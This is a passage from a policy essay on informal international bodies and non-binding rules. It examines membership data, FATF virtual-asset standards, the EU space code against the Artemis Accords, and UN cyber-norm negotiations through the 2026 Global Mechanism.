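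Under the narrower definition, a body can also leave the category. By 2017, 36 of the 149 bodies had acquired a secretariat, a treaty or both, and 19 had ceased to exist without a replacement. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal in their sense. Some informal venues therefore become formal, just as non-binding texts can become binding, and a state that was absent at the start may later face an established organisation.

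### Are informal bodies smaller?

In 2000, the median informal organisation had 14 members and the median formal one had 16. Informal bodies are small, as predicted, but so are most formal ones. The United Nations and the World Trade Organization, which people tend to think of as typical formal organisations, are unusually large.

Vabulas and Snidal nevertheless conclude that informal bodies are generally smaller, with an average of 24 members compared with 37 for formal bodies. The two results are compatible, since a few very large organisations can raise an average without changing the median. In the IIGO 2.0 comparison, 13% of formal bodies have more than 100 members, compared with 4% of informal ones. Differences in definition and date may account for some of the remaining gap between the two studies.

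The data are evidence against the claim that informal bodies are typically much smaller than formal ones. But few informal bodies are very large. This matters for the thesis that non-binding rules narrow who shapes policy, because small or poor countries can most reliably expect a seat in a near-universal organisation.

The data on formal organisations also contain errors. Both teams use the Correlates of War dataset, the standard list, which is supposed to include only bodies with a treaty. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, found that as many as 30 bodies on it, including APEC, are informal. Combining this list with one of informal organisations without correcting these errors makes the two kinds of organisation look more alike than they are.

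### Separate circles of states

Two organisations with 14 members each may have the same 14 members or 28 different ones. To capture this, Roger and Rowan looked at which states share memberships and calculated a score called *modularity*. The calculation divides states into groups, takes the share of links that fall inside the groups, and subtracts the share expected by chance given how many links each state has. They report the score for the division that makes this difference largest.

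Suppose states A, B and C all share memberships with one another, as do D, E and F, but no state shares a membership with any state in the other trio. All the links fall within the trios, compared with the half expected by chance, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding one link between the trios lowers it to about 0.36. If all six states share memberships with one another, they don't form distinct groups and the score is 0.

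States sort themselves into separate circles more in informal organisations than in formal ones. The score for informal organisations is higher in every period and rose slightly in the 1990s, while the score for formal ones has been very stable, with a slight fall in that decade. The near-universal organisations probably explain part of the difference, since each links almost every state to every other.

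Roger and Rowan do not settle why informal membership is more fragmented. Like-minded states may have separated from the rest and set up their own bodies, which would fit the argument that informality narrows participation. Or states with little in common may increasingly need to work together and choose informal bodies because these cost less and are more flexible. That would be closer to what supporters of informality describe.

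Fragmentation makes reputation less effective at holding states to non-binding promises, because a state that breaks its word in one group may deal with different partners in the next.

### Which states join

Almost every state has joined more organisations, both formal and informal, since the early 1960s. This partly supports the view that informal rules widen participation, because informal bodies have not been limited to the states that first used them. But the relative gap between the most and least active joiners has grown for informal organisations, while it has stayed constant or shrunk for formal ones.

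Roger and Rowan find that Western European and North American states belong to more informal bodies than other states do, and that these bodies make up a larger share of their memberships. Many African and West Asian states belong to the fewest, and most of Asia and Latin America falls in between. This partly corrects an older view that Asian states prefer informality while Western states prefer legal formality. Asia-Pacific states do lean towards informal bodies, but Western states have joined more of them.

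IIGO 2.0 shows similar results for the states with the most and the fewest memberships. The G8 countries (the G7 and Russia) rank highest, with 47 to 59 each. Small states in sub-Saharan Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific have between 5 and 10, and two-thirds of all states have fewer than 20.

China, Russia, India and Brazil are among the most frequent participants in informal intergovernmental bodies, according to Westerwinter and colleagues, who take their list of these bodies from Vabulas and Snidal. The same four states are much less involved in initiatives that states run with companies and non-governmental organisations, where the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are prominent. Kenya and South Africa are also among the top twenty states in those initiatives. Frequent participation seems to have more to do with a state's size and wealth than with whether it is Western.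 Participation in formal organisations is more balanced across states.

Some of the unevenness may come from how researchers find organisations. Both teams began with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a commercial directory. Roger and Rowan expect that they undercounted memberships in the developing world and in bodies that do not work in international languages. Vabulas and Snidal warn that they may favour bodies from developed countries and those with a larger internet presence.

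Bush, Hadden and Pavlik (2024), in *How Many International Non-Governmental Organizations Are There?*, checked the Yearbook against national registries and a global list of humanitarian groups. They found that the Yearbook is more likely to include organisations based in wealthier and more democratic countries. They studied non-governmental organisations, which are probably harder to trace than bodies made up of states, so the size of the bias may be different for state bodies even if its direction is the same.

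Undercounting probably does not explain the whole gap. Researchers would have to have missed about 40 memberships for a country with eight recorded ones to match the least active G8 member.

The figures are also getting old. Roger and Rowan's published data stop in 2010, Westerwinter and colleagues' stop in 2014, and IIGO 2.0 has a single count from 2017. The published results therefore can't show whether the gap between active and inactive joiners has kept growing, and they predate the recent wave of AI initiatives. Roger and Rowan are extending their dataset to 2025 and have offered other researchers a pre-release version.

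### What a membership list leaves out

Membership data show which states had a seat, but not whether they shaped any rules. Westerwinter and colleagues point out that informal institutions rarely give members voting rights, including weaker members, which leaves powerful states freer to use their control of the agenda. A seat in an informal body may therefore give a small state less influence than a seat with a vote in a formal one. Formal rules don't guarantee influence either. The World Bank has formal rules, but by custom its president has always been an American.

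The membership lists don't show why a state is absent. It may not have been invited, or it may have declined, lacked the money to send officials, or had no reason to attend. Peru's absence from the Weimar Triangle of France, Germany and Poland, for example, does not make that group exclusive.

Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African states' low membership in informal organisations may reflect a preference for formal ones, which have permanent staff who can provide technical help and aid, and which offer attractive posts to national elites. If so, these states stay out partly by choice, but unequal means shape that choice, since a rich government has less need of a secretariat's help.

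Both datasets also count only states, so they cannot show whether informal settings admit companies, experts and civil society, which is the central claim of the widening thesis. The best available evidence for that claim is a count of venues. Westerwinter and colleagues found 74 initiatives in 1990 in which states worked with businesses and non-governmental organisations, and 559 in 2014. Over the same period, informal bodies of states alone grew from 28 to 82, and the number of formal organisations grew by only about 7%. Non-state groups can therefore take part in many more venues than before, though these counts do not measure their influence there.

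### Roger's explanation: domestic politics and power

The usual explanation for the growth of informal bodies is that they suit urgent, uncertain or sensitive problems. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers this incomplete, partly because bodies that deal with the same problem in different regions, such as money laundering, often differ in how formal they are. Roger's alternative starts inside governments:

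1. A cross-border problem leads some part of each government to take charge of cooperation. Politicians and their ministries tend to prefer a treaty, which brings prestige and ties the hands of their successors. Independent agencies, such as securities regulators, tend to prefer an informal body, because a treaty would let legislators and diplomats into their affairs.
2. Neither always gets its first choice. A ministry may settle for an informal body if opponents at home could block a treaty. An agency that has to share its delegation with ministries may end up with something more formal than it wanted.
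3. Governments then bargain. If they disagree about the form, the outcome should be closest to what the most powerful of them want.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) illustrates all three steps. American officials negotiated a formal International Trade Organization in the 1940s, met opposition at home and built up the looser GATT instead. European governments may have preferred the formal version, but they had to accept the GATT. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision needed less bargaining over its form, because central banks and regulators dominated the field and both preferred informality.

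Roger tested the theory on 90 organisations, formal and informal, that 25 members of the OECD created among themselves between 1950 and 2005. Using lists of the negotiators, Roger scored each delegate from an independent agency +1 and every other delegate −1. An organisation's autonomy score is the sum of its countries' average delegate scores, each multiplied by that country's share of the group's combined economic output.

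Suppose a country with 80% of the output sends three agency officials and one ministry official, and so averages 0.5. Its partner, with the other 20%, sends only ministry officials and scores −1. The total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, which leans slightly towards the agencies. Roger measured domestic opposition in a similar way, using an index of how many actors in each country could veto policy.

Other things equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the autonomy score made an informal organisation about 20 percentage points more likely, and the same increase in domestic obstacles made one about 13 points more likely. More scope for cheating made an informal organisation about 15 points less likely. A greater need for confidentiality also made one less likely, by about 9 points, although the usual explanation predicts the opposite.

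Agencies may take the lead mainly on easy problems, which would have produced informal bodies anyway. Roger therefore compared organisations that faced similar problems and domestic obstacles but differed in how much agencies led the talks. The effect remained, but the estimates were less certain.

The evidence about power is weaker. Weighting countries by economic output assumes that bigger economies have more power but doesn't test this. A separate check found no clear effect from having the United States, Britain or France as a member.

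Roger's later book, *The Origins of Informality*, links the growth of informal bodies to political polarisation and the spread of regulatory agencies in powerful states. According to IBEI, the Barcelona institute where Roger was a researcher, the book concludes that institutions have grown in number but declined in quality.

If Roger is right, informality can narrow participation at home by bypassing legislators, even if no foreign government is left out. Membership data can't show this, because Roger and Rowan record the United States as a member whether the State Department or a regulator attends. Roger also doubts that the explanation works in the same way for autocracies, where rulers face fewer domestic obstacles and agencies are less independent. It therefore can't simply be extended to China or Russia, two of the states that join informal organisations most often.

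## Selective membership and the states that follow rules they did not write

Critics of informal rule-making worry most that the states that end up following the rules are left out of the forums that write them. Powerful governments that write a text in a forum of their choice can put pressure on outsiders through access to their markets, or by publishing a list of countries that fall short. Some outsiders also copy a finished rule because that takes less work than writing a new one. This is less worrying, because they have much more choice than a government that adopts a rule to keep its banks connected to New York and London.

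### Choosing the forum

The argument about forums owes a lot to Benvenisti and Downs's *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), which starts from the fragmentation of international law, meaning the spread of regulatory bodies with overlapping powers and unclear boundaries. Benvenisti and Downs think this fragmentation is partly deliberate, because powerful states maintain it to preserve their dominance at a time when people increasingly see hierarchy as illegitimate. Many legal theorists instead regard it as healthy competition.

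They argue mainly that separate forums weaken the bargaining position of less powerful states. Suppose a country without satellites wants help with space technology, and the launching states want its support for rules on debris. In a general forum, it can trade its support for that help and team up with countries that want different favours. If the launching states settle the debris rules in a separate group, it has nothing to trade. Splitting the rules among separate groups also makes it harder for international bodies to fit them back together. And because nobody seems to have designed the result, powerful states escape blame for its faults.

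Benvenisti and Downs list four strategies: making many narrow agreements, negotiating in one-off or rarely convened settings, limiting the authority of treaty bodies, and switching regimes or threatening to leave. Non-binding texts make at least two of these easier, since a government can call a one-off meeting without a treaty and start a new forum without formally leaving the old one.

The right to refuse may not help outsiders much. *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2014) quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to that of computer users upgrading their operating system. Users can decline but may then find that other people's software no longer works for them.

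The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that regulatory power comes mainly from the size of a government's internal market, so the United States and the European Union matter most. If they agree with each other but many other states object, they write a "club standard" in a body with restricted membership and press the rest to adopt it. If they disagree, each promotes its own standard, which gives outsiders some choice.

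### Soft law against existing law

A government that dislikes a rule already in force can also use a new forum to promote a text that contradicts it. Most writers treat soft law as a substitute for binding law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, add that states often use each to undermine the other.

Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Two UN agencies run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which adopts voluntary food standards. Since 1995, however, a World Trade Organization agreement has presumed national food-safety rules to be lawful if they conform to those standards. A voluntary standard could therefore affect a binding trade dispute, so both sides had a reason to fight over its wording.

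Shaffer and Pollack argue that this kind of conflict changes both types of law. Delegates in the soft forum bargain harder and persuade each other less, so the forum loses some of the flexibility that made it attractive. The binding rule becomes less certain because it now has a competing text.

Weaker states can use this tactic too. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to prefer harder instruments when they are sure of their interests and can win enough support, and to settle for soft law when they can't. They cite the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who found that developing countries moved talks on intellectual property to forums closer to their interests. The United States and the EU still have larger markets and more staff, and they can play smaller countries off against each other in bilateral talks. But once a country has to put a rule into practice, its own officials and firms may have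 more influence than the governments that wrote the rule.

### The Financial Action Task Force and virtual assets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, illustrates the whole mechanism. Its recommendations are not a treaty. In October 2018 it extended them to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and to the companies that exchange, transfer or store these assets. Under a detailed note issued in June 2019, governments must assess the risks, license or register the companies, and supervise them. They must also apply the "Travel Rule", which requires a company that sends virtual assets to pass on information about the sender and the recipient.

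According to FATF (2026), its global network has 205 jurisdictions, mostly countries. Of these, 38 answered its latest survey as FATF members, so fewer than a fifth of the network seems to have a seat of its own. The others belong to nine regional bodies, which take part in FATF meetings on their behalf. FATF members decide by consensus. In early 2019 the FATF asked companies to comment on the part of the draft note that dealt with transfers. Outsiders therefore had some access to the drafting, but a small country outside the FATF could not block the text.

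Assessors then rate every country in the network, whether or not it is an FATF member. By April 2026 they had rated 149 jurisdictions on the virtual-asset rules. One was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were non-compliant. Roughly three-quarters of the assessed members were largely compliant, compared with about a quarter of the assessed non-members.

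This gap could exist because members wrote rules that suited them, or because richer countries have more supervisors. FATF itself points to low capacity. The results for MONEYVAL, the European regional body, somewhat favour the second explanation. About half of its assessed jurisdictions were largely compliant even though they are not FATF members. Only 13 of the assessed members of all the other regional bodies combined were. So wealth, or closeness to EU law, seems to matter apart from membership.

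The pressure comes from two public lists. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses under "increased monitoring" (the grey list) and calls for stronger measures against a few others (the black list). Grey-listing does not oblige anyone to stop doing business with a country, but it may make banks and investors more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But the FATF lists countries for their overall record on money laundering, so this figure does not show how much pressure the virtual-asset rules add.

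Many governments have responded by changing their laws more than their practice. In the 2026 survey, 83% of respondents said they had passed Travel Rule legislation, but almost half of those had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. 124 of 145 respondents said they had assessed the risks of virtual assets, but assessors judged that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the requirement on risk. The FATF assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that did not answer the survey have made no progress.

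A government may also ban virtual-asset companies. About 23% of respondents did so wholly or partly in 2026, up from 11% in 2023. But a government that bans them still has to assess the risks and find companies that operate illegally. A country that never wanted a cryptocurrency industry must therefore pay to enforce rules it had little part in writing. It can enforce them half-heartedly, as the enforcement figures suggest many do, which gives it some influence over what the rules mean in practice but no say over what assessors will measure next time.

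### Two texts on outer space

The FATF's members have a strong means of pressure. Two voluntary texts on space show what happens when drafters have to attract signatures instead.

In 2006 the UN General Assembly asked for proposals to build confidence between states in space, and the EU started work on a code of conduct in 2008, according to Irsten in *The consultation process for the International Code of Conduct*. The EU held three open consultations, in Kiev, Bangkok and Luxembourg, during 2013 and 2014.

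Governments outside the EU could propose changes and influence the draft to some degree, but the EU kept control of the text. *The International Code of Conduct*, a critical essay in The Space Review, compares two versions. The later one added a reference to preventing an arms race in space, apparently to placate Russia and China. The EU left out the stronger wording on militarisation that some participants wanted.

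In July 2015 the EU invited governments to UN headquarters in New York to negotiate an international code of conduct for outer space activities. Reaching Critical Will's *Negotiations on International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* reported beforehand that the EU's draft would be the basis for the talks. Delegations from 109 states came. Some objected that the talks had no UN mandate, so the EU could not negotiate the text there as a UN document. They also argued that if the General Assembly did give a mandate, countries would be free to propose rival texts. The EU would then have lost control of the draft.

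The delegates therefore spent the week discussing the code "in a non-negotiating mode", according to a summary that Marchisio, the chair, issued on the chair's own authority (*Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*, 2015). Marchisio concluded that the option with the most support was to negotiate within the UN under a General Assembly mandate. In early 2016 Arms Control Today reported that the EU still had no timetable for further talks, and the code never opened for signature.

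The Artemis Accords are a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies in space. The Space Review's *The Artemis Accords at five* traces them to US negotiations with Japan over a planned station in lunar orbit. Gabriel Swiney, then a lawyer at the US State Department, was negotiating the agreement when the Japanese side noted that it did not cover the broader questions of going to the Moon together. NASA and the State Department developed the Accords to fill that gap.

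Japan heard about the plan in 2019 and signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020, along with Australia, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. AIP's *US Artemis Accords Hit 50 Signatories in 2024* (2024) credits the seven US partners with helping to create the text, though it's unclear how much they changed. Later signatories join a finished document. The Accords had 59 signatories by December 2025, and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026).

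| | EU space code | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | European Union | NASA and the US State Department |
| Who could change the text | States at open consultations could propose changes; the EU decided | The first partners, to an unclear extent; later signatories accept the text |
| Signatories | None | 78 by 28 October 2026 |
| Main benefit | Safer orbits, which non-signatories would enjoy too | Closer ties with NASA's Moon programme |

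Late signatories of the Accords can still influence what the vaguer provisions mean. One provision concerns "safety zones" around activities on the Moon to prevent harmful interference. When 39 of the then 56 signatories met in Sydney in September 2025, they were still discussing how large a zone should be and what counts as interference. NASA says 30 countries attended a further workshop in May 2026. But Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, a minister from the United Arab Emirates who co-chaired the Sydney meeting, said some members were still looking for what they could contribute. Presumably a country with a lunar programme will have more to say about safety zones than one without.

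The Accords also interpret the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies. Under the Accords, extracting resources does not in itself count as appropriation. Supporters can say this only clarifies the treaty. A state that reads the treaty differently could see the provision as the tactic Shaffer and Pollack describe, in which governments use a non-binding text to weaken a binding one. Each new signature makes that state's reading harder to defend, even though the new signatory had no part in writing the provision.

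### Did exclusion defeat the code?

The code's drafters consulted far more widely than the Accords' drafters did, yet the code failed and the Accords have spread. So leaving states out of the drafting can't be enough to make a text fail.

Some opponents of the code also objected to more than the procedure. Russia and China wanted a binding treaty on weapons in space and had their own draft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015), they won the support of Brazil, India, South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Motherboard's *We Might Be Close to an International Code of Conduct* nevertheless reported that most of the 109 states present generally supported the code. If both accounts are right, many governments liked the code's content but not how the EU was pursuing it. There were American objections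 too, and the essay in The Space Review argued that signing would squander the country's advantage in space.

The complaints about process seem to have been more than a pretext. Marchisio records that many participants wanted negotiations open to all interested states, whatever their level of development. Many also wanted the code to help countries gain knowledge and technology, the kind of trade between issues that Benvenisti and Downs think small forums prevent. The EU's control of the draft probably made it easier for Russia and China to find allies. The summary does not name the governments behind each view, so it can't show how many would have accepted the same text under a UN mandate.

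A more convincing explanation is that the two texts depended on outsiders in different ways. Debris from one country's satellite can hit any other country's, so a code without Russia and China would have achieved much less. The EU sought universal support at UN headquarters, which also gave its opponents a chance to object to the procedure. The United States could start the Accords with a few partners, outside any forum where others could stop it. It could also offer countries a closer partnership with NASA. Alicia Brown, a former NASA official, recalled that the Accords helped Bill Nelson, then the agency's head, get meetings abroad because they were an easy way for countries to deepen that partnership.

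Exclusion still causes problems in the second case. China leads a separate group that plans a research station on the Moon, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* calls it China's equivalent of the Accords. If both groups want to work at the same site, a rule on safety zones that only one of them accepts will do little to resolve disputes between them.

### When a small group is defensible

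Defenders of clubs can point out that some rules everyone now accepts began with very few authors. NASA wrote guidelines on space debris in 1995, and the essay in The Space Review notes that the voluntary guidelines the United Nations adopted in 2007 drew heavily on them. However, a UN committee negotiated its own version, which any member could have blocked. Rules that begin with a few authors can therefore still be shaped by many if a broader body reopens the text before adopting it. So far the Accords have gained signatories without being reopened. American officials say the Accords help advance UN talks on space resources, and if those talks produce a different text, the Accords may come to resemble the debris guidelines.

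Clubs can also admit new members. The FATF began with 16 and now has at least 38. A newcomer gains a say in later revisions but has to accept the rules already in place. The FATF considers a candidate's economic and financial importance, which favours countries such as India and Indonesia over the small economies that may be most vulnerable to grey-listing. Judging by the membership data, informal bodies in general can grow without the least active states becoming more active. Enlargement answers the critics only if the club admits the countries its rules affect most before it settles the next text.

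The third defence is that universal bodies can deadlock. At the New York talks, some participants pointed to the "persistent stalemate" of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where Russia and China had proposed their treaty. That forum works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. But it has only 65 members, while the General Assembly, which includes every UN member, can adopt a resolution by vote. The decision rule therefore contributes to deadlock at least as much as the number of states does.

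Consensus sometimes works. In June 2019, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose members include Russia, China and the United States, adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. They address many of the same safety and debris issues as the EU's code. The committee began the work in 2010 and had hoped to finish in 2016. Deadlock is a good reason to start with a club when a single government can veto any text, or when the problem is too urgent for a nine-year process.

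## Cyber norms: a closed expert group compared with an open one

The EU's space code and the Artemis Accords differed in content, sponsors and what they offered signatories, so it is hard to isolate the effect of who could help write them. UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace allow a fairer comparison, because the subject has stayed much the same since 2004 and the norms have been non-binding throughout, but the rules of admission changed. Only 15 to 25 governments had seats at first, while every UN member has been able to take part since 2019.

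### Twenty governments write eleven norms

Russia raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1998 and wanted a treaty on "information weapons". The United States and its allies would not negotiate one. The two sides eventually settled for an informal forum to study the issue (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024, *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*). This became the Group of Governmental Experts, which met in six rounds between 2004 and 2021.

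The "experts" were usually diplomats nominated by their governments. The UN disarmament office's *Information Security Fact Sheet* (2019) lists 15 seats in each of the first three rounds, 20 in the fourth and 25 in each of the last two. The group did not control its own membership as a club does, since the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set it up.

The closed group was small, but its 2004–05 and 2016–17 rounds still ended without consensus. The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats, so even a small group included the governments most likely to block one another.

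The fourth round, from July 2014 to June 2015, produced eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. Under these norms, states should, among other things, stop others from using their territory for malicious cyber operations, protect their own critical infrastructure, respect human rights online, and take reasonable steps to keep technology supply chains secure.

Under the norm on infrastructure attacks, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure through activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). Taken literally, this rules out nothing that was lawful before, which probably made the norm easier for rival powers to accept.

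The General Assembly then welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. The norms now had the formal support of the whole UN, almost ten times as many governments as the 20 that had written them.

### Opening the talks to every state

In December 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies on cyber norms. The United States had proposed another expert group, and Russia had proposed an Open-ended Working Group that any UN member could join. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that many states supported both to avoid taking sides. The open group reported in 2021, and a successor with a five-year mandate held 11 sessions between December 2021 and July 2025.

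| Group | Who could take part | Period | Result for the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth expert group | 20 states | July 2014 to June 2015 | Wrote the eleven norms |
| Sixth expert group | 25 states | December 2019 to 2021 | Added detailed guidance on the norms |
| First open group | All UN members | 2019 to 2021 | Reaffirmed the norms and asked states to survey how they apply them |
| Second open group | All UN members | December 2021 to July 2025 | Reaffirmed the norms and discussed a checklist for applying them; agreed no new norm |

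Many more governments used the open format. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, counted between 71 and 92 states speaking at each session of the second open group. That is about four times as many as had seats in the expert group that wrote the norms, but less than half of the UN's members. The count leaves out states that only supported a joint statement, such as the EU's. The number of African states that spoke rose markedly over the years, and in some cases doubled.

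Small states also spoke about the norms themselves. In Kastelic's figures, 36 delegations, including Fiji, Mauritius and El Salvador, did so at least ten times.

It is less clear which format reaches consensus faster. The fourth expert group needed about 11 months to agree on the norms. The second open group agreed on its first progress report about seven months after it started, but took over three and a half years to reach its final one. Neither figure measures speed well, because the experts agreed on the norms only in their fourth round, 11 years after the process began, and the open group's first report mostly confirmed what already existed.

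*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) records consensus in four of the six expert groups and in both open groups. These are too few cases to compare success rates, but they show that nearly 200 governments can agree on a text about a sensitive security issue, even when any one of them could block it.

The closest comparison is between the sixth expert group and the first open group, which worked in the same years and shared a support team. Both reached consensus in 2021, but the closed group again wrote the more detailed text. Its 25 experts explained what states are expected to do under the norms and how to put them into practice, while the open group gave more general advice, such as sharing good practice.

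But the two ran in parallel, so diplomats may have left the detail to the experts. The expert group was also more open than the reputation of earlier expert groups suggests. UNODA's *Group of Governmental Experts* describes plans for two informal consultations with all UN members and talks with regional organisations such as the African Union. Governments without a seat could comment before the experts finished, but they had no vote.

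### New rules or old ones?

The second open group's mandate allowed it to change the norms or add new ones. Before a session in 2024, its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, invited specific proposals. States and non-state groups put forward several, including some about AI, but none won consensus.

The group also set up a global directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, and agreed the design of a permanent UN forum. It asked Gafoor to draft a checklist of practical steps for applying the norms and discussed the draft, but the final report only "took note" of it. Governments that had never sat in an expert group could shape all of this work. But the wider group mostly endorsed what the smaller one had written on the norms themselves.

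Because the talks required consensus, any state that liked the existing norms could block a change. Negotiators also treat the agreed norms as an *acquis*, a body of settled results that nobody should reopen. The governments that wrote the first text therefore kept an advantage after the talks opened to everyone else.

Most latecomers may have been content with the norms. Kastelic found no state on record explicitly opposing them, and in 2023 most states that spoke on the subject called them a sufficient framework and wanted to focus on applying them. If so, the lack of new norms reflects agreement more than exclusion.

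Cuba and Iran objected that the 2015 process had not been inclusive enough to represent universal agreement, and argued that adding norms would give states that had been absent a chance to contribute. Kastelic replies that the General Assembly welcomed the norms and that later resolutions repeated the call to follow them. This is good evidence of endorsement, but it doesn't address the complaint about who wrote the text.

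The complaint was about substance as well as procedure. Cuba and Iran also supported a binding treaty, as did Russia. Although Russia had sat in the expert groups that drafted the norms, it argued that voluntary norms benefit only states with more advanced cyber capabilities.

None of this shows that openness prevented new norms. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list the war in Ukraine, other conflicts and states' worries about sovereignty among the reasons the second open group did not achieve more. The open group also inherited a finished list of norms, while the experts of 2014 had an obvious gap to fill. A closed group might also have failed to agree on a twelfth norm in 2025, just as the 25 experts of 2017 failed to agree on a report.

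Each format was sponsored by a great power that had some reason to want its own forum to succeed, so the two were not neutral experiments. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes the open group's final report as significantly watered down, but governments may have accepted a weaker text because they wanted the permanent forum that came with it.

### The permanent forum in 2026

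That forum, usually called the Global Mechanism, is open to all UN members and replaces both earlier formats. It will hold a plenary session each year and a review conference every five years, and two thematic groups will do more detailed work.

Disputes about control of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security began at its organisational session in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia challenged how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, was nominated, and insisted that only governments make decisions, always by consensus.

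The first substantive plenary, on 20–24 July, adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), López chose Australia and Egypt to lead the thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on building states' capacity. Nicaragua and Venezuela, among others, argued that the members should have made these appointments. The thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026.

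The old disagreement about the norms continues in the new forum. At the July session, Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The EU wanted the talks to focus on implementing the existing framework, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

### One objection is enough

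The talks were opened to all states, but not to everyone else. Companies and civil society groups had no seats among the governmental experts, but they could try to influence the experts from outside. Microsoft, for example, published its own principles for cyber norms before the 2012–13 expert group finished its work.

The open groups let organisations apply to attend, but any state could veto an applicant that lacked official consultative status at the UN. In the first open group, a state did not have to give a reason for its objection. More than 100 organisations and individuals asked for greater transparency in an open letter. In 2022 Gafoor issued revised rules that kept the veto but urged states to use it "judiciously" and invited, but did not require, them to explain the general nature of each objection.

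Companies could also attend without other governments' approval if a friendly government included them in its delegation, as the United States did with Microsoft in the first open group.

The Global Mechanism kept the veto. UNODA's published rules let the chair hold informal consultations for up to three months after an objection. The chair may then propose admitting the organisation anyway, but only if there is consensus, which in practice requires the objecting state to give way.

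*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar are not neutral observers, because their own organisations were among those blocked. But the EU, whose Institute for Security Studies was also blocked, reported a similar proportion, with objections to 43 of 70 applicants. The counts differ, perhaps because they include different categories of applicant, but by either count states kept out more than half.

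According to UNIDIR's summary of the July session, some governments defended the objections, arguing that the agreed rules allow them and that they help keep the discussions from becoming politicised. Every state accepted the procedure in 2025, but Hakmeh and Kaspar complain that a safeguard meant for exceptional cases has become a general bar.

The organisations that did get in had a limited role. At the July meeting set aside for them, 14 asked to speak and received four minutes each, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). They could comment on the issues, but only states may negotiate and decide.

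Blocked organisations can still send written comments and take part in the thematic groups, because objections apply only to formal meetings. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) argues that this is a poor substitute, since input counts for much less once states have negotiated a text. But if the Global Mechanism's thematic groups come to prepare recommendations that the plenary later adopts, organisations that speak in them may have more influence than those that address the plenary for four minutes.

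Hakmeh and Kaspar add that the exclusions probably hurt poorer governments most. A rich state can consult its own companies and pay for research, but a small delegation may depend on the experts it meets at the UN. If they are right, keeping out non-state groups also makes states' participation less equal.

### Why the norms remain non-binding

Sukumar and colleagues ask why states have stayed with voluntary norms for two decades even though cyber operations have become more severe. They emphasise two causes.

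One is rivalry among several powers. The United States saw itself as the strongest actor in cyberspace and did not want a treaty limiting its operations, which is largely why Russia and China did want one. It is harder to explain why those two kept working on voluntary texts. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that Russia cares less about whether rules are binding than about having forums where the United States must negotiate with others as equals. China has used the talks to win support for "cyber-sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. Countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa can side with different camps in different negotiations.

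The other cause is the influence of private actors. Companies own much of the internet's infrastructure, and their technical standards and terms of use already work as rules. Governments therefore find it easier to encourage companies than to impose obligations on them. In 2013, for example, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software". Companies and security researchers objected that the definition also covered legitimate work such as testing systems for weaknesses, and in 2017 the members added exemptions.

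It also helps that the norms borrow the language of international law. This lets the United States and its allies present them as applications of existing law, while Russia and China can pick out the rules that suit them.

Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the same powers were finishing negotiations on a binding UN treaty on cybercrime when Sukumar and colleagues wrote. Perhaps governments are more willing to accept binding rules about criminals than about their own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

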